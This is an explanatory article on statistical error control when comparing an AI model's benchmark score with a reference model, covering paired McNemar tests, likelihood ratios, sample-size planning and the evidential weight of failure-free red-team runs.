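# Controlling statistical error when a new AI model is compared with a reference model

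## Two models, 400 questions and the errors a comparison can make

An evaluation of an AI model is a test with a fixed list of questions or tasks, called items. An item can be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software bug that the model must repair. The evaluator gives the model each item, grades the responses and reports the model's score, which is the share of items it solved. Some evaluations give partial credit, but in the simplest kind the model either solves an item or fails it.

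Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, that a model's score is meaningful mainly in comparison with other models' scores. Evaluators therefore usually run two models, a new one and a reference model, which may be its predecessor or a rival. The higher score is evidence that one model is more capable, but that evidence can be misleading. Evaluators cannot eliminate this risk, but they can decide before the run how large a risk to accept.

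Suppose two models answer the same 400 questions once each. The reference model solves 240 of them (60%) and the new model solves 260 (65%).

| | Reference solves | Reference fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model solves | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| New model fails | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Both models solve 200 of the questions, and neither solves another 100. The five-point lead comes entirely from the remaining 100, the discordant items, which exactly one model solves. The new model solves 60 of these and the reference model solves 40. The correlation between the two sets of answers is about 0.47, which is ordinary. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models on popular evaluations.

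Is the new model better?

### Which questions, and which answers

Chance enters the example in two places, first in the choice of questions. The evaluator could have asked 400 other questions of the same kind, and some of those would have suited the reference model better. Miller treats an evaluation's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, so the score estimates how the model would do on the whole population.

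Whether this kind of chance matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the listed questions only, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Few people care about these 400 questions for their own sake, so here "better" will mean better at questions of this kind.

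The second place is the answers. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking at random among the plausible next tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes its highest-scoring token, which removes the deliberate randomness "but not quite all of it" (*M-GATE*, 2026). Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change which token is chosen when the scores are close. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating identical prompts at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for llama3.1-8b. Many of those differences will be in wording and won't affect the grade.

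On long tasks the grade often does change between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve set-ups ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks, changing nothing between runs. Each set-up combined a model, a temperature and the software through which the model issues commands. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. One set-up at temperature 0 scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then diverged at one phrase. One run went on to search a single file and failed to fix the bug, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed it. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on office software, a model earned 19 of 28 points on a task in one run and none in another.

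*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), however, measured the leftover variation in token probabilities across several models and types of chip, and found it similar from model to model and negligible wherever a model gave one token nearly all the probability. The paper concludes that benchmark gaps between models more likely come from the models than from this noise. That seems right for large gaps and averages, but a single run can still score two or three points too high.

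Miller's formula puts the two sources together. Imagine asking a model the same question endlessly: the share of correct answers is its mean score on that item. For *n* independently drawn items, the variance of the overall score is then

(variance of the mean scores across items + average variance of the answers within an item) / *n*.

Adding items shrinks both terms, while asking the same items again shrinks only the second. In Miller's illustration, items are spread evenly from impossible to certain. The variance is 1/12 between items and 1/6 between answers to the same item, so two thirds of the total variance comes from the answers when the model answers each item once. Six answers per item would cut the total by five ninths. In *L2-Bench* (2026), an evaluation with 1,000 language-teaching tasks and three runs of each, differences between tasks made up 85–92% of the variance. Once an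 evaluator has a few answers per item, adding items is usually a better use of resources than collecting more answers to the same ones. The two models in the example answered each item once, so their 60–40 split reflects chance in both the choice of items and the answers.

### The terms of a test

The null hypothesis is the claim the evaluator tests, usually that the two models are equally capable. In the example, the null hypothesis is that the true gap over all questions of this kind is zero and the five-point difference is due to chance.

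To test the null hypothesis, the evaluator computes a number from the data, called a test statistic. The null distribution describes how that number would vary over repeated evaluations if the null hypothesis were true. For example, the test statistic could be the number of discordant items that the new model answers correctly. With 100 discordant items and two equally capable models, its null distribution would have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5.

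The threshold is the value that the statistic must reach before the evaluator declares a difference. Here it is a number of wins above 50. An evaluator who also wants to detect a new model that is worse needs a second threshold, equally far below 50. A later section, on pairs from a public leaderboard, gives the value.

A false alarm, or type I error, is declaring a difference between two models that are equally good. For example, the new model might happen to win enough discordant items to pass the threshold, leading the evaluator to announce an improvement. Moving the threshold further from 50 makes false alarms rarer. Many fields accept a false-alarm rate of 5% by convention. Evans (2024) notes in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* that particle physicists commonly use a rate of about six in ten million, that some statisticians have proposed 0.5% as a general standard, and that nobody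 has settled the matter.

A missed difference, or type II error, is a failure to declare a difference that exists. For example, a new model that is truly five points better might win only 54 of the 100 discordant items, too few to declare a difference. Power is the probability of avoiding this error. If the models disagree on a quarter of the 400 questions and the evaluator accepts a 5% false alarm rate, the usual approximation gives a power of only about one half for detecting a true five-point gain.

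So failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the models are equal. Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, attribute this to the fixed false-alarm rate. However many items the evaluator adds, the chance of wrongly rejecting a true null hypothesis stays at 5%, and the test does not measure the evidence for that hypothesis.

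The statistician Richard Royall argued for using the likelihood ratio instead, which is how many times more probable the observed data are under one hypothesis than under another. In the example, it could be the probability of a 60–40 split if the new model has a 60% chance of winning each discordant item, divided by the probability of the same split if that chance is 50%. The evaluator picks a number *k* (Royall mentions 8, 20 and 32) and counts the evidence as strong when the ratio reaches *k* in favor of either hypothesis.

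Misleading evidence is a ratio that reaches *k* in favour of the false hypothesis. This would happen if the two models were equal but the observed split was at least *k* times more probable under a 60% chance than under equality. Weak evidence is a ratio that does not reach *k* in either direction. If the new model had won 53 discordant items and the reference 47, that result would be a little over twice as probable under equality as under a 60% chance, far short of the threshold of 8. Dennis and colleagues show that the probabilities of misleading and weak evidence shrink towards zero as the sample grows. This holds even when neither hypothesis is exactly true, in which case misleading evidence means strong evidence for the hypothesis that is further from the truth. An evaluator cannot tell from a result whether it is misleading. The probability of misleading evidence is therefore a tool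 for planning an experiment, as *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) stresses, and does not belong in the report of a result.

### Why the threshold comes first

An error rate describes how often a decision rule would be wrong over many imagined repetitions of the evaluation. The rate is meaningless if the evaluator chooses the rule to fit the data. The new model won 60 discordant items. An evaluator who has seen that number could set the threshold at 60 to announce an improvement or at 61 to report no change, and either threshold would sound reasonable. An evaluator who always set the threshold just below the new model's lead would declare that model better in nearly half of all comparisons between equal models.

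Evans describes a subtler, innocent version. An investigator falls just short of the threshold, collects more data, tests everything together and passes. The chance of a false alarm is now the original 5% plus the chance of missing at the first stage and passing at the second, so it exceeds 5% even if the investigator is honest. In the example, this would mean asking a few hundred more questions because the result on the first 400 came close to the threshold. Evaluators can use methods that allow for extra looks at the data, but they have to build them into the plan.

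For likelihood ratios, too, *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* (2016) recommends choosing *k* at the planning stage, along with a sample large enough to make both weak and misleading evidence unlikely.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compares four models on the same 433 questions in two languages, so it is about the same size as the example. One aim was to find out whether a model did equally well in both languages. A test that finds no difference cannot establish this, so the study set a margin of five percentage points beforehand and tested whether the gap lay within it. The new model in the example also leads by five points, and seeing that lead first could influence the choice of margin.

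### The promised rate and the real one

When an evaluator sets the threshold for 5% false alarms, 5% is the nominal error rate. The achieved rate is the false alarm rate in practice, which can differ from the nominal rate when the procedure's assumptions fail. The usual assumptions are that the items are a random, independent sample from the population of interest and that the evaluator has estimated the noise correctly. Dennis and colleagues find that when the statistical model (the equations used to analyse the scores) is wrong, the achieved rate can be below, equal to or above the nominal rate.

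Underestimating the noise raises the false positive rate. If the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the measured gap, is twice what the evaluator believes, a nominal 5% rate becomes about 33%. Miller found that the standard error for DROP, a reading-comprehension evaluation that asks many questions about each passage, was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping of questions by passage. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) likewise warns that underestimated variation in evaluations across many languages can inflate the number of "significant" differences between models.

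Overestimating the noise has the opposite effect. If the evaluator in the example ignores that both models answered the same questions and treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 400, the calculated noise is too large. The false positive rate is then under 1% instead of the nominal 5%, but the power to detect a true five-point gain drops from about a half to about a quarter.

### What hangs on the answer

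Developers make these comparisons whenever they claim that a new model beats the last one. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a gain of two or three points over a predecessor, measured in a single run, may be just chance. Some companies choose which model to deploy based on such gains, but many published comparisons give them no way to tell whether a gain is due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks (standard sets of items) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

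Governments also compare models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) lists comparing the capabilities of different models and assessing the risk of cyber misuse as typical reasons to evaluate, and recommends that evaluators state the purpose of an evaluation before they start. In July, NIST (2026) opened a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. NIST also circulated draft guidance on automated evaluations early in the year, and acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

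Safety decisions can depend on the same comparison. A developer that has thoroughly tested one model for dangerous abilities and judged it safe to release may want to rely on those tests for its successor, which is reasonable only if the successor is no more capable at the tasks in question. In a release announcement, a false alarm is the more serious error because it leads the developer to claim an improvement that doesn't exist, while a missed difference only leaves a real improvement unclaimed. In a safety decision, a missed difference is more serious because it lets the developer release a more dangerous model on the basis of its predecessor's tests, while a false alarm only leads to some extra testing. An evaluation that misses a five-point gain half the time is therefore a poor safeguard for that decision, however strictly it controls false alarms.

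## Fixing how often a likelihood ratio will mislead: 520 trials without a failure

A safety decision needs protection against missed differences as well as false alarms. Two rules based on the likelihood ratio provide both. As the number of items grows, one rule keeps the false-alarm rate constant, and the other keeps the ratio required for strong evidence constant.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the older rule in the early 1930s. The evaluator specifies two hypotheses, chooses a false-alarm rate such as 5%, and calculates the likelihood-ratio cut-off that produces that rate. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other rule with the same or a lower false-alarm rate has more power. Dennis and colleagues call the cut-off "a rapidly moving target" because it changes whenever the number of items changes.

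Royall's rule fixes the cut-off *k* and lets the error rates change. His benchmarks of 8 and 32 come from an experiment with two urns, one all white balls and the other half white and half black. The experimenter draws balls from one urn, replacing each before the next draw. Each white ball is twice as probable from the all-white urn, so three in a row give a ratio of 8 and five in a row give 32. Evans finds these values arbitrary, since nobody has shown that a ratio of 8 means the same thing in every problem. The urn example still helps in interpreting the numbers, and an evaluator can calculate the risk of error for any choice of *k*.

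Taper, Ponciano and Dennis (2022), in *Entropy, Statistical Evidence, and Scientific Inference*, credit Royall with treating the two hypotheses symmetrically, so neither is privileged as the null hypothesis.

### Why misleading evidence is rare

Whatever the sample size, the probability of misleading evidence is at most 1/*k*. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the two models are equally capable, and the evaluator compares equality with some alternative, such as a 60% chance that the new model wins each discordant item. Collect every possible result that would give a ratio of at least *k* in favour of the alternative. Each of these results is at least *k* times more probable under the alternative than under equality. Its probability under equality is therefore at most 1/*k* of its probability under the alternative. Adding up over the whole collection gives

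P(ratio ≥ *k*, if equal) ≤ P(ratio ≥ *k*, if the alternative is true) / *k* ≤ 1/*k*.

The last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. With *k* = 8, the evaluator will be misled at most 12.5% of the time, and with *k* = 32, at most 3.125%.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, derive the same bound from a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds, and the likelihood ratio is the gambler's wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, the wealth averages one dollar under any betting strategy, so the probability that it reaches *k* dollars is at most 1/*k*. Their version also holds when an evaluator checks the ratio after every item, which matters for early stopping.

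The bound is loose. For large samples the log of the ratio is roughly normal, which gives a sharper answer. Let *c* be the distance between the two hypotheses, measured in standard errors. When equality is true, the log ratio has mean −*c*²/2 and standard deviation *c*, so the probability of misleading evidence is

Φ(−*c*/2 − ln *k* / *c*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* attributes this formula to Royall and calls it the "bump function", after its shape. When the hypotheses are very close together, hardly any result can reach *k*, so the probability is near zero. When they are far apart, the data rarely point to the wrong one. The peak lies between, at *c* = √(2 ln *k*), where the probability is Φ(−√(2 ln *k*)). That is 2.1% for *k* = 8, 0.7% for *k* = 20 and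 0.4% for *k* = 32. In large samples, no alternative that the evaluator names in advance can push the risk above these figures.

Because of the bump, adding items can raise the risk of misleading evidence before lowering it. In the running example, eleven straight wins for the new model would give a ratio of only 7.4, so an evaluator with eleven discordant items cannot get misleading evidence for a 60% share at *k* = 8. Dennis and colleagues show that the risk is greatest when the number of items equals ln *k* divided by the average log ratio per item. For a 60% share against equality, that is about 102 discordant items, so the example, with 100, is very close to the point of greatest risk.

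### The example at k = 8

Each item the new model wins multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each item it loses multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Sixty wins and forty losses give 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, which is weak evidence at *k* = 8. Changing one loss to a win multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so 61 wins and 39 losses would give about 11, which is strong evidence.

Strong evidence for equality requires 49 wins or fewer. A 50–50 split falls just short, with a ratio of 7.7 in favour of equality, so 50 to 60 wins is weak evidence. If the models are equal, the probability of misleading evidence is 1.8% and the probability of weak evidence is 52%. If the new model's true share of wins is 60%, these probabilities are 1.7% and 52%. In both cases, the evaluator has about a 46% chance of getting strong evidence for the truth.

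An evaluator should not treat 60 wins and 61 wins as different in kind. Taper and colleagues list among their requirements for a measure of evidence that it should vary continuously, with no threshold that a result must pass before it counts. They also suggest a category between weak and strong, "prognostic" evidence, which favours one hypothesis but is not sufficient on its own. The evaluator in the example should report "7.5 to 1 in favour of a 60% share over equality". The threshold is mainly useful earlier, when the evaluator decides how many questions to ask.

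To plan an evaluation, the evaluator first picks a *k* that makes misleading evidence rare enough, then adds items until weak evidence is rare enough too. The table shows this for *k* = 8, again comparing a 60% share with equality. Its last two columns give the result needed to declare the new model better in a one-sided 5% test, which checks only for improvement.

| Discordant items | Wins for a ratio of 8 | Misleading evidence, if equal | Weak evidence, if share is 60% | Wins for a one-sided 5% test | Ratio at that number of wins |
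|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 1.8% | 52% | 59 | 5.0 for 60% |
| 200 | 116 | 1.4% | 24% | 113 | 3.3 for 60% |
| 300 | 171 | 0.9% | 12% | 165 | about even |
| 400 | 226 | 0.5% | 6% | 217 | 3.6 for equality |
| 1,000 | 556 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 527 | 13,000 for equality |

In the example the models disagree on a quarter of the questions, so getting 300 discordant items takes about 1,200 questions. An evaluator who accepts a one-in-eight chance of an inconclusive result should ask that many, three times as many as in the example. Raising *k* to 32 with the same 300 items would cut the chance of misleading evidence to 0.3% but raise the chance of weak evidence to 22%. Planning for a 55% share, a gain of two and a half points, would take roughly four times as many items as planning for 60%. The evaluator also has to guess the rate of disagreement, since the number of discordant items is unknown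 until both models have answered.

### Rejecting equality when the data support it

The two rules disagree in the bottom row of the table. With 1,000 discordant items, a one-sided 5% test rejects equality at 527 wins. The new model would win about 500 items under equality and about 600 if its true share were 60%. A result of 527 is much closer to 500, and is about 13,000 times more probable under equality than under a 60% share. An evaluator using the test to choose between these two hypotheses would therefore reject the one the data strongly favour. *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*, a set of lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, makes the general point that data are not necessarily evidence against a hypothesis when the most powerful test rejects it.

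The cause is the fixed false-alarm rate. With 1,000 items, the test has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a true 60% share but still has close to a 5% chance of a false alarm. Few evaluators would choose that balance deliberately. Under Royall's rule, the risk of misleading evidence is about 0.02% in each direction. Evans mentions a recommendation to lower the false-alarm rate as the sample grows, but he notes that few people follow it and doubts that it addresses the underlying problem.

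The rejection is still useful to the many evaluators who want to know whether the new model is better at all, since 527 wins in 1,000 is mild evidence that it is. That result is about four times as likely if the new model's true share of wins is 52.7% as it is if the two models are equal. At the example's rate of disagreement, a 52.7% share is a gain of just over one percentage point. It would be a mistake to read the rejection as support for the five-point gain that the evaluator had in mind when planning the test.

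In small samples the mismatch is reversed. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and 0.05 is the usual threshold for declaring a difference. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) shows that in coin tossing a p-value of 0.05 cannot correspond to a likelihood ratio above 6.8. Counting wins among discordant items is a coin-tossing problem, so a result with a p-value near 0.05 will generally count as weak evidence at *k* = 8, whatever alternative the evaluator picks.

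### 520 prompts and no failures

The same arithmetic applies to red-team evaluations, in which testers send a model hostile prompts and count how often it produces harmful output. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how much evidence a developer has when it reports that a new model produced none. Her main case has 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and compares a reference failure rate with half that rate. She chose a halving because, she says, it is the improvement that safety reports claim most often.

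Suppose the reference rate is one failure in 1,000 prompts and the improved rate is one in 2,000. The probability of no failures in 520 prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰ at the reference rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰ at the improved rate. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.77, so a run without failures favours the improved rate by only 1.3 to 1. One failure favours the reference rate by 1.54 to 1. Both results are much weaker evidence than a likelihood ratio of 8.

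Royall's planning calculation would have shown, before anyone sent a prompt, that 520 trials would almost certainly produce only weak evidence, whichever rate is true. Even zero failures, the best possible result, would not be strong evidence for the improved rate. Each failure roughly doubles the ratio in favour of the reference rate, so strong evidence for the reference rate needs at least four failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would produce four or more in about one evaluation in 500.

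The same 520 prompts give stronger evidence at higher failure rates, and Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks. With a reference rate of 1% and an improved rate of 0.5%, a run with no failures favours the improved rate by about 14 to 1. Even a single failure favours it by nearly 7 to 1, because a model at the reference rate would fail about five times. Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, a run with no failures becomes more informative than a run with one once the reference rate passes about 0.13%.

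A likelihood ratio of fourteen to one is strong evidence by Royall's lower benchmark of *k* = 8, but the evaluator gets it only if the model never fails. A model that fails 0.5% of the time will get through 520 prompts without a failure with probability 0.995⁵²⁰, which is about 7%. On average it fails two or three times. Anything from one to six failures is weak evidence, and the better model gives that result about 91% of the time. In the remaining 2% or so of evaluations, it fails seven or more times, which is strong evidence for the wrong rate. If the model's true failure rate is the reference rate, weak evidence is less common, at about 73%.

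This follows from comparing a rate with half of it. The worse model's chance of having no failures is close to the square of the better model's chance, so the likelihood ratio is about one divided by the better model's chance. A longer failure-free run is therefore stronger evidence, but the better model is less likely to produce one. Kaur calculates that at a 1% reference rate, 915 prompts without a failure would favour the improved rate by 100 to 1. A model at the improved rate would achieve that in about 1% of evaluations. Her sample sizes account for how strong the evidence from a failure-free run would be, but not for how likely such a run is.

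An evaluator who wants to tell a 1% failure rate from 0.5% should expect some failures and count them. With about 2,800 prompts, the chance of strong evidence for the true rate is around 80%, and the chance of misleading evidence is under 2% in either direction. A run without failures is more useful when the rates are further apart. If the choice is between 1% and 0.1%, 520 prompts without a failure favour the lower rate by about 110 to 1, and a model at the lower rate has a 59% chance of producing that result.

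Usually the evaluator does not know the reference model's failure rate either and has to measure it in the same way, which takes more prompts. Kaur estimates that a 5% test on 520 prompts has only a 23% chance of distinguishing a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.5% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model, and the largest of the eight test sets she examined has 2,100. Kaur acknowledges that her estimates use assumed failure rates and treat prompts as independent. Many prompts are variations on the same template, so the real chance of detecting a difference is lower than she estimates.

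Besides running more prompts, an evaluator can use a procedure that better separates safe models from unsafe ones, because, as Kaur points out, the likelihood ratio depends on how differently the procedure performs on the two. Suppose an expert campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the model survives one such campaign, the evidence favours safety by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. With a reference rate of one in 1,000, matching that would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure. If the campaign instead broke 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, surviving it would be only weak evidence of safety. Evaluators therefore cannot judge the strength of a null result from the success rate that red teams usually report unless they also know how often the same attack works on an acceptable model. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and she notes that developers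 almost never publish measured ones.

She also derives the threshold from the harm each error would do, whereas Royall based his on an urn example. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator initially considers both hypotheses equally probable, the evidence for safety should reach 100 to 1 before release. This answers Evans's complaint that 8 and 32 are arbitrary, but it relies on the evaluator's prior beliefs, which Royall wanted to keep separate from the evidence.

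### The choice of alternative

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and the evaluator chooses both. The 60–40 split favours a 60% share over equality by 7.5 to 1, but a 55% share over equality by only 4.5 to 1, and it slightly favours equality over a 70% share. Royall accepted this because, in his view, data can be evidence only for one hypothesis over another. An evaluator can make the choice less arbitrary by using the smallest gain that would change the decision as the alternative to equality.

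Even then, a large ratio may be better evidence against the null hypothesis than for the alternative. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a file of supposedly random bits that the program zip can compress. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio against true randomness, so heavy compression is strong evidence that the bits are not random, but it doesn't show that they came from the probability distribution implicit in zip's code. Similarly, a high ratio for a 60% share over equality could come from a new model whose true share is 65%, or one that is much better at algebra and no better at anything else.

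The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a more damaging version of the complaint in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), using Royall's own example of a shuffled deck whose top card turns out to be the ace of diamonds. That card is 52 times more probable if the deck consists of 52 aces of diamonds than if the deck is normal. Whatever card comes up, someone can propose a matching trick deck and claim a ratio of 52 against the normal one. An evaluator could likewise propose that the new model was bound to win exactly the 60 items it won and lose the 40 it lost. The results are 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable under that hypothesis than under equality, and the evaluator could construct a matching hypothesis for any other result.

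Royall replied that the ratio of 52 is real evidence, and that people remain unconvinced because they had good reason to think trick decks are rare. Mayo objects that this relies on the investigator's prior opinions to catch bad inferences, when the investigator is the person most likely to be biased. A plausible hypothesis can also come from searching the data. If an evaluator finds no overall difference and then discovers that the new model is better at chemistry, the claim is plausible but poorly tested. The likelihood ratio would be the same if the evaluator had predicted the chemistry result.

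In the comments on Mayo's post, Michael Lew argues that likelihoods are comparable only within a single statistical model, which would rule out comparing the "bound to happen" hypothesis with an ordinary one. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger asks in reply what stops anyone from widening the model to include both. Lew's restriction would still allow the comparison in the chemistry result, because both hypotheses there fit in the same statistical model.

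The 1/*k* bound offers a better defence, provided the evaluator names the alternative before seeing the data. Someone who names "52 aces of diamonds" before turning over the card will be misled by a normal deck one time in 52, as the bound allows, whereas someone who names the matching trick deck afterwards will be misled every time. The damage depends on how freely the evaluator can search. In the example, choosing the best-fitting share after seeing the data, in either direction, raises the risk of misleading evidence from 1.8% to about 3.5%. Searching through dozens of subjects would raise it far more. Mayo is therefore right that a ratio means little without knowing how the evaluator arrived at the hypotheses, and the remedy is to publish them before the run.

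### Error probabilities and unknown parameters

Mayo argues that error probabilities, which Royall used only for planning, also belong in the assessment of the evidence. She quotes Pearson and Neyman's warning from 1930 that the likelihood ratio alone cannot control the risk of rejecting a true hypothesis.

Likelihood ratios and p-values are closely related. Dennis and colleagues show that a p-value is the probability of misleading evidence if *k* is set equal to the observed ratio. For the 60 wins in the example, the one-sided p-value is 2.8%, which is how often two equal models would produce a ratio of 7.5 or more in the new model's favour. An evaluator can publish both the ratio and the p-value, since they measure different things. Only the p-value changes if the evaluator looked at the data several times or tried several hypotheses.

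Unknown parameters are a harder problem for likelihood ratios. The proof of the 1/*k* bound requires each hypothesis to assign a definite probability to every result, but "the new model is better" covers every share above 50%. Evaluators commonly replace the unknown parameters with the values that fit the data best, which produces a profile likelihood. Evans objects that a profile likelihood is often not the probability of the data under any hypothesis, so it loses the justification for using likelihoods. *A composite likelihood ratio approach* reports Royall's reply that the large-sample limit of Φ(−√(2 ln *k*)) still holds for profile likelihoods. Taper and colleagues concede that the plain ratio works well only when the hypotheses have no unknown parameters and one of them is true. They replace it with corrected measures that estimate which hypothesis is closer to the truth. The corrections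 include the penalties for extra parameters that a later section applies to eight safety benchmarks.

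## Forty pairs from a public leaderboard: the paired test and its threshold

Unknown parameters cause less trouble when both models answer the same questions and the evaluator compares them item by item. A test that uses only the discordant items, those that exactly one model answers correctly, doesn't require knowing how hard the questions are or how much the two models' abilities overlap.

The paired test does need the results for each question. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the new model solved 260 of the 400 questions and the reference model 240. The new model might have solved everything the reference model solved plus 20 more. It would have won all 20 discordant items, which two equal models would almost never produce. Or the models might have disagreed on 300 questions, the most that these totals allow, with the new model winning 160 and losing 140. Two equal models would produce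 a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Chandrahas (2026) ran into this problem in *evalci*, a paper on a software package for comparing evaluation results, when analyzing nine models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Only the total scores were public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions.

Much of the recent work on such comparisons builds on five recommendations by Miller. Evaluators should report a standard error with every score and allow for groups of related questions (covered in a later section). They should reduce the noise in the answers, for example by asking each question several times. They should also test the difference between two models question by question, and calculate beforehand whether the evaluation has enough questions. Later authors have measured how much some of this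 advice helps and have corrected parts of it.

### A coin toss for each disagreement

If two models are equally capable, they solve the same share of all questions of this kind. Each model's share consists of the questions both models solve plus the questions only that model solves. Since the first part is the same for both models, the second part must be equal too. A discordant item is therefore as likely to be solved by one model as by the other, like a fair coin toss.

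Let *b* be the number of items that only the new model solved and *c* the number that only the reference model solved. In *b* + *c* fair tosses, the expected number of wins is (*b* + *c*)/2 and the standard deviation is √(*b* + *c*)/2. The number of standard deviations by which *b* exceeds its expected value is then

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

The square of *z*, (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), is McNemar's statistic, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, who published the test in 1947. For a 5% false-alarm rate, *z* must reach 1.96 in either direction, so the statistic must reach 3.84.

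In the example the statistic is 20²/100 = 4.0, so *z* is 2.0 and the p-value is 0.046. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would add the variances of the two scores and get a standard error of 3.4 percentage points for the gap. The five-point lead would then give *z* = 1.46 and a p-value of about 0.14. The unpaired calculation includes noise from differences in question difficulty. This noise affects both models alike, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question.

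The 300 questions on which the models agree do not affect the test, but they do affect the size of the gap. With 4,000 questions in total, the same 60–40 split would give the same p-value but a lead of only half a point. Miller therefore recommends reporting the gap with its own standard error, calculated from the question-by-question differences. In the example, the standard error is 2.5 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 9.9 points.

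### Three versions of the test

McNemar's statistic uses the normal curve to approximate the distribution of coin tosses, while the exact test adds up the coin-toss probabilities themselves. Two equal models would split 100 discordant items 60–40 or more unevenly, in either direction, 5.7% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.057. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. A split of exactly 60–40 in either direction has a probability of about 2.2%, and subtracting half of that from the exact p-value gives 0.046.

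At the 5% threshold, the difference is significant under McNemar's statistic and the mid-p version, but not under the exact test. The table gives the number of wins each test requires and its false positive rate when two equal models have 100 discordant items.

| Test | p-value for the 60–40 split | Wins needed out of 100 | False alarms if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the pairing | 0.14 | 64 | 0.7% |
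| McNemar's statistic | 0.046 | 60 | 5.7% |
| Mid-p | 0.046 | 60 | 5.7% |
| Exact test | 0.057 | 61 | 3.5% |

No version has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, because wins come in whole numbers and raising the threshold by one win lowers the rate from 5.7% to 3.5%. The rate also depends on the number of discordant items, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. With 99 discordant items, McNemar's test still requires 60 wins but has a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%.

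Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, accounted for this variation by calculating the false-alarm rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios, each with 10 to 100 matched pairs and a nominal rate of 5%. The exact test was too cautious, averaging 2.0% and never exceeding 3.7%. McNemar's statistic exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The mid-p version never exceeded 5% and had almost as much power as McNemar's statistic. They recommend the mid-p version, or McNemar's statistic where small overshoots are acceptable, and advise against the exact test.

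All three versions have credible supporters, so an evaluator who has already seen the 60–40 split can get either verdict by choosing the test, which amounts to choosing a threshold of 60 or 61. Moving the threshold by one question can raise the false-alarm rate only slightly, but it can reverse the verdict. Evaluators can prevent this by naming the version in the evaluation plan, and publishing the split lets readers apply whichever version they prefer.

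A fixed rule also removes the choice of test. The package that Chandrahas describes uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant items and otherwise uses McNemar's statistic with a "continuity correction", which subtracts one from the difference between wins and losses. Fagerland and colleagues found this corrected statistic as overcautious as the exact test. In the example it gives a p-value of 0.057. The rule is consistent but will miss some real differences.

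The versions of the test differ most in small evaluations. With seven wins and one loss, McNemar's statistic gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact test gives 0.070. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) more broadly criticize Miller's first recommendation, which is to base standard errors on the central limit theorem (averages of many independent scores roughly follow a normal curve). They find that the resulting error bars are usually far too narrow when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. In a paired test, the number of discordant items matters more than the total number of questions. If two models disagree on 3% of 400 questions, the test uses only those 12.

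### How many questions

The evaluator can turn the test around to find the number of questions it needs. Let *d* be the true gap and *s* the share of items that are discordant. On each question, the new model's score minus the reference model's is 1, 0 or −1. The average of its square is *s*, so its variance is *s* − *d*². Over *n* questions the standard error of the measured gap is

√((*s* − *d*²) / *n*).

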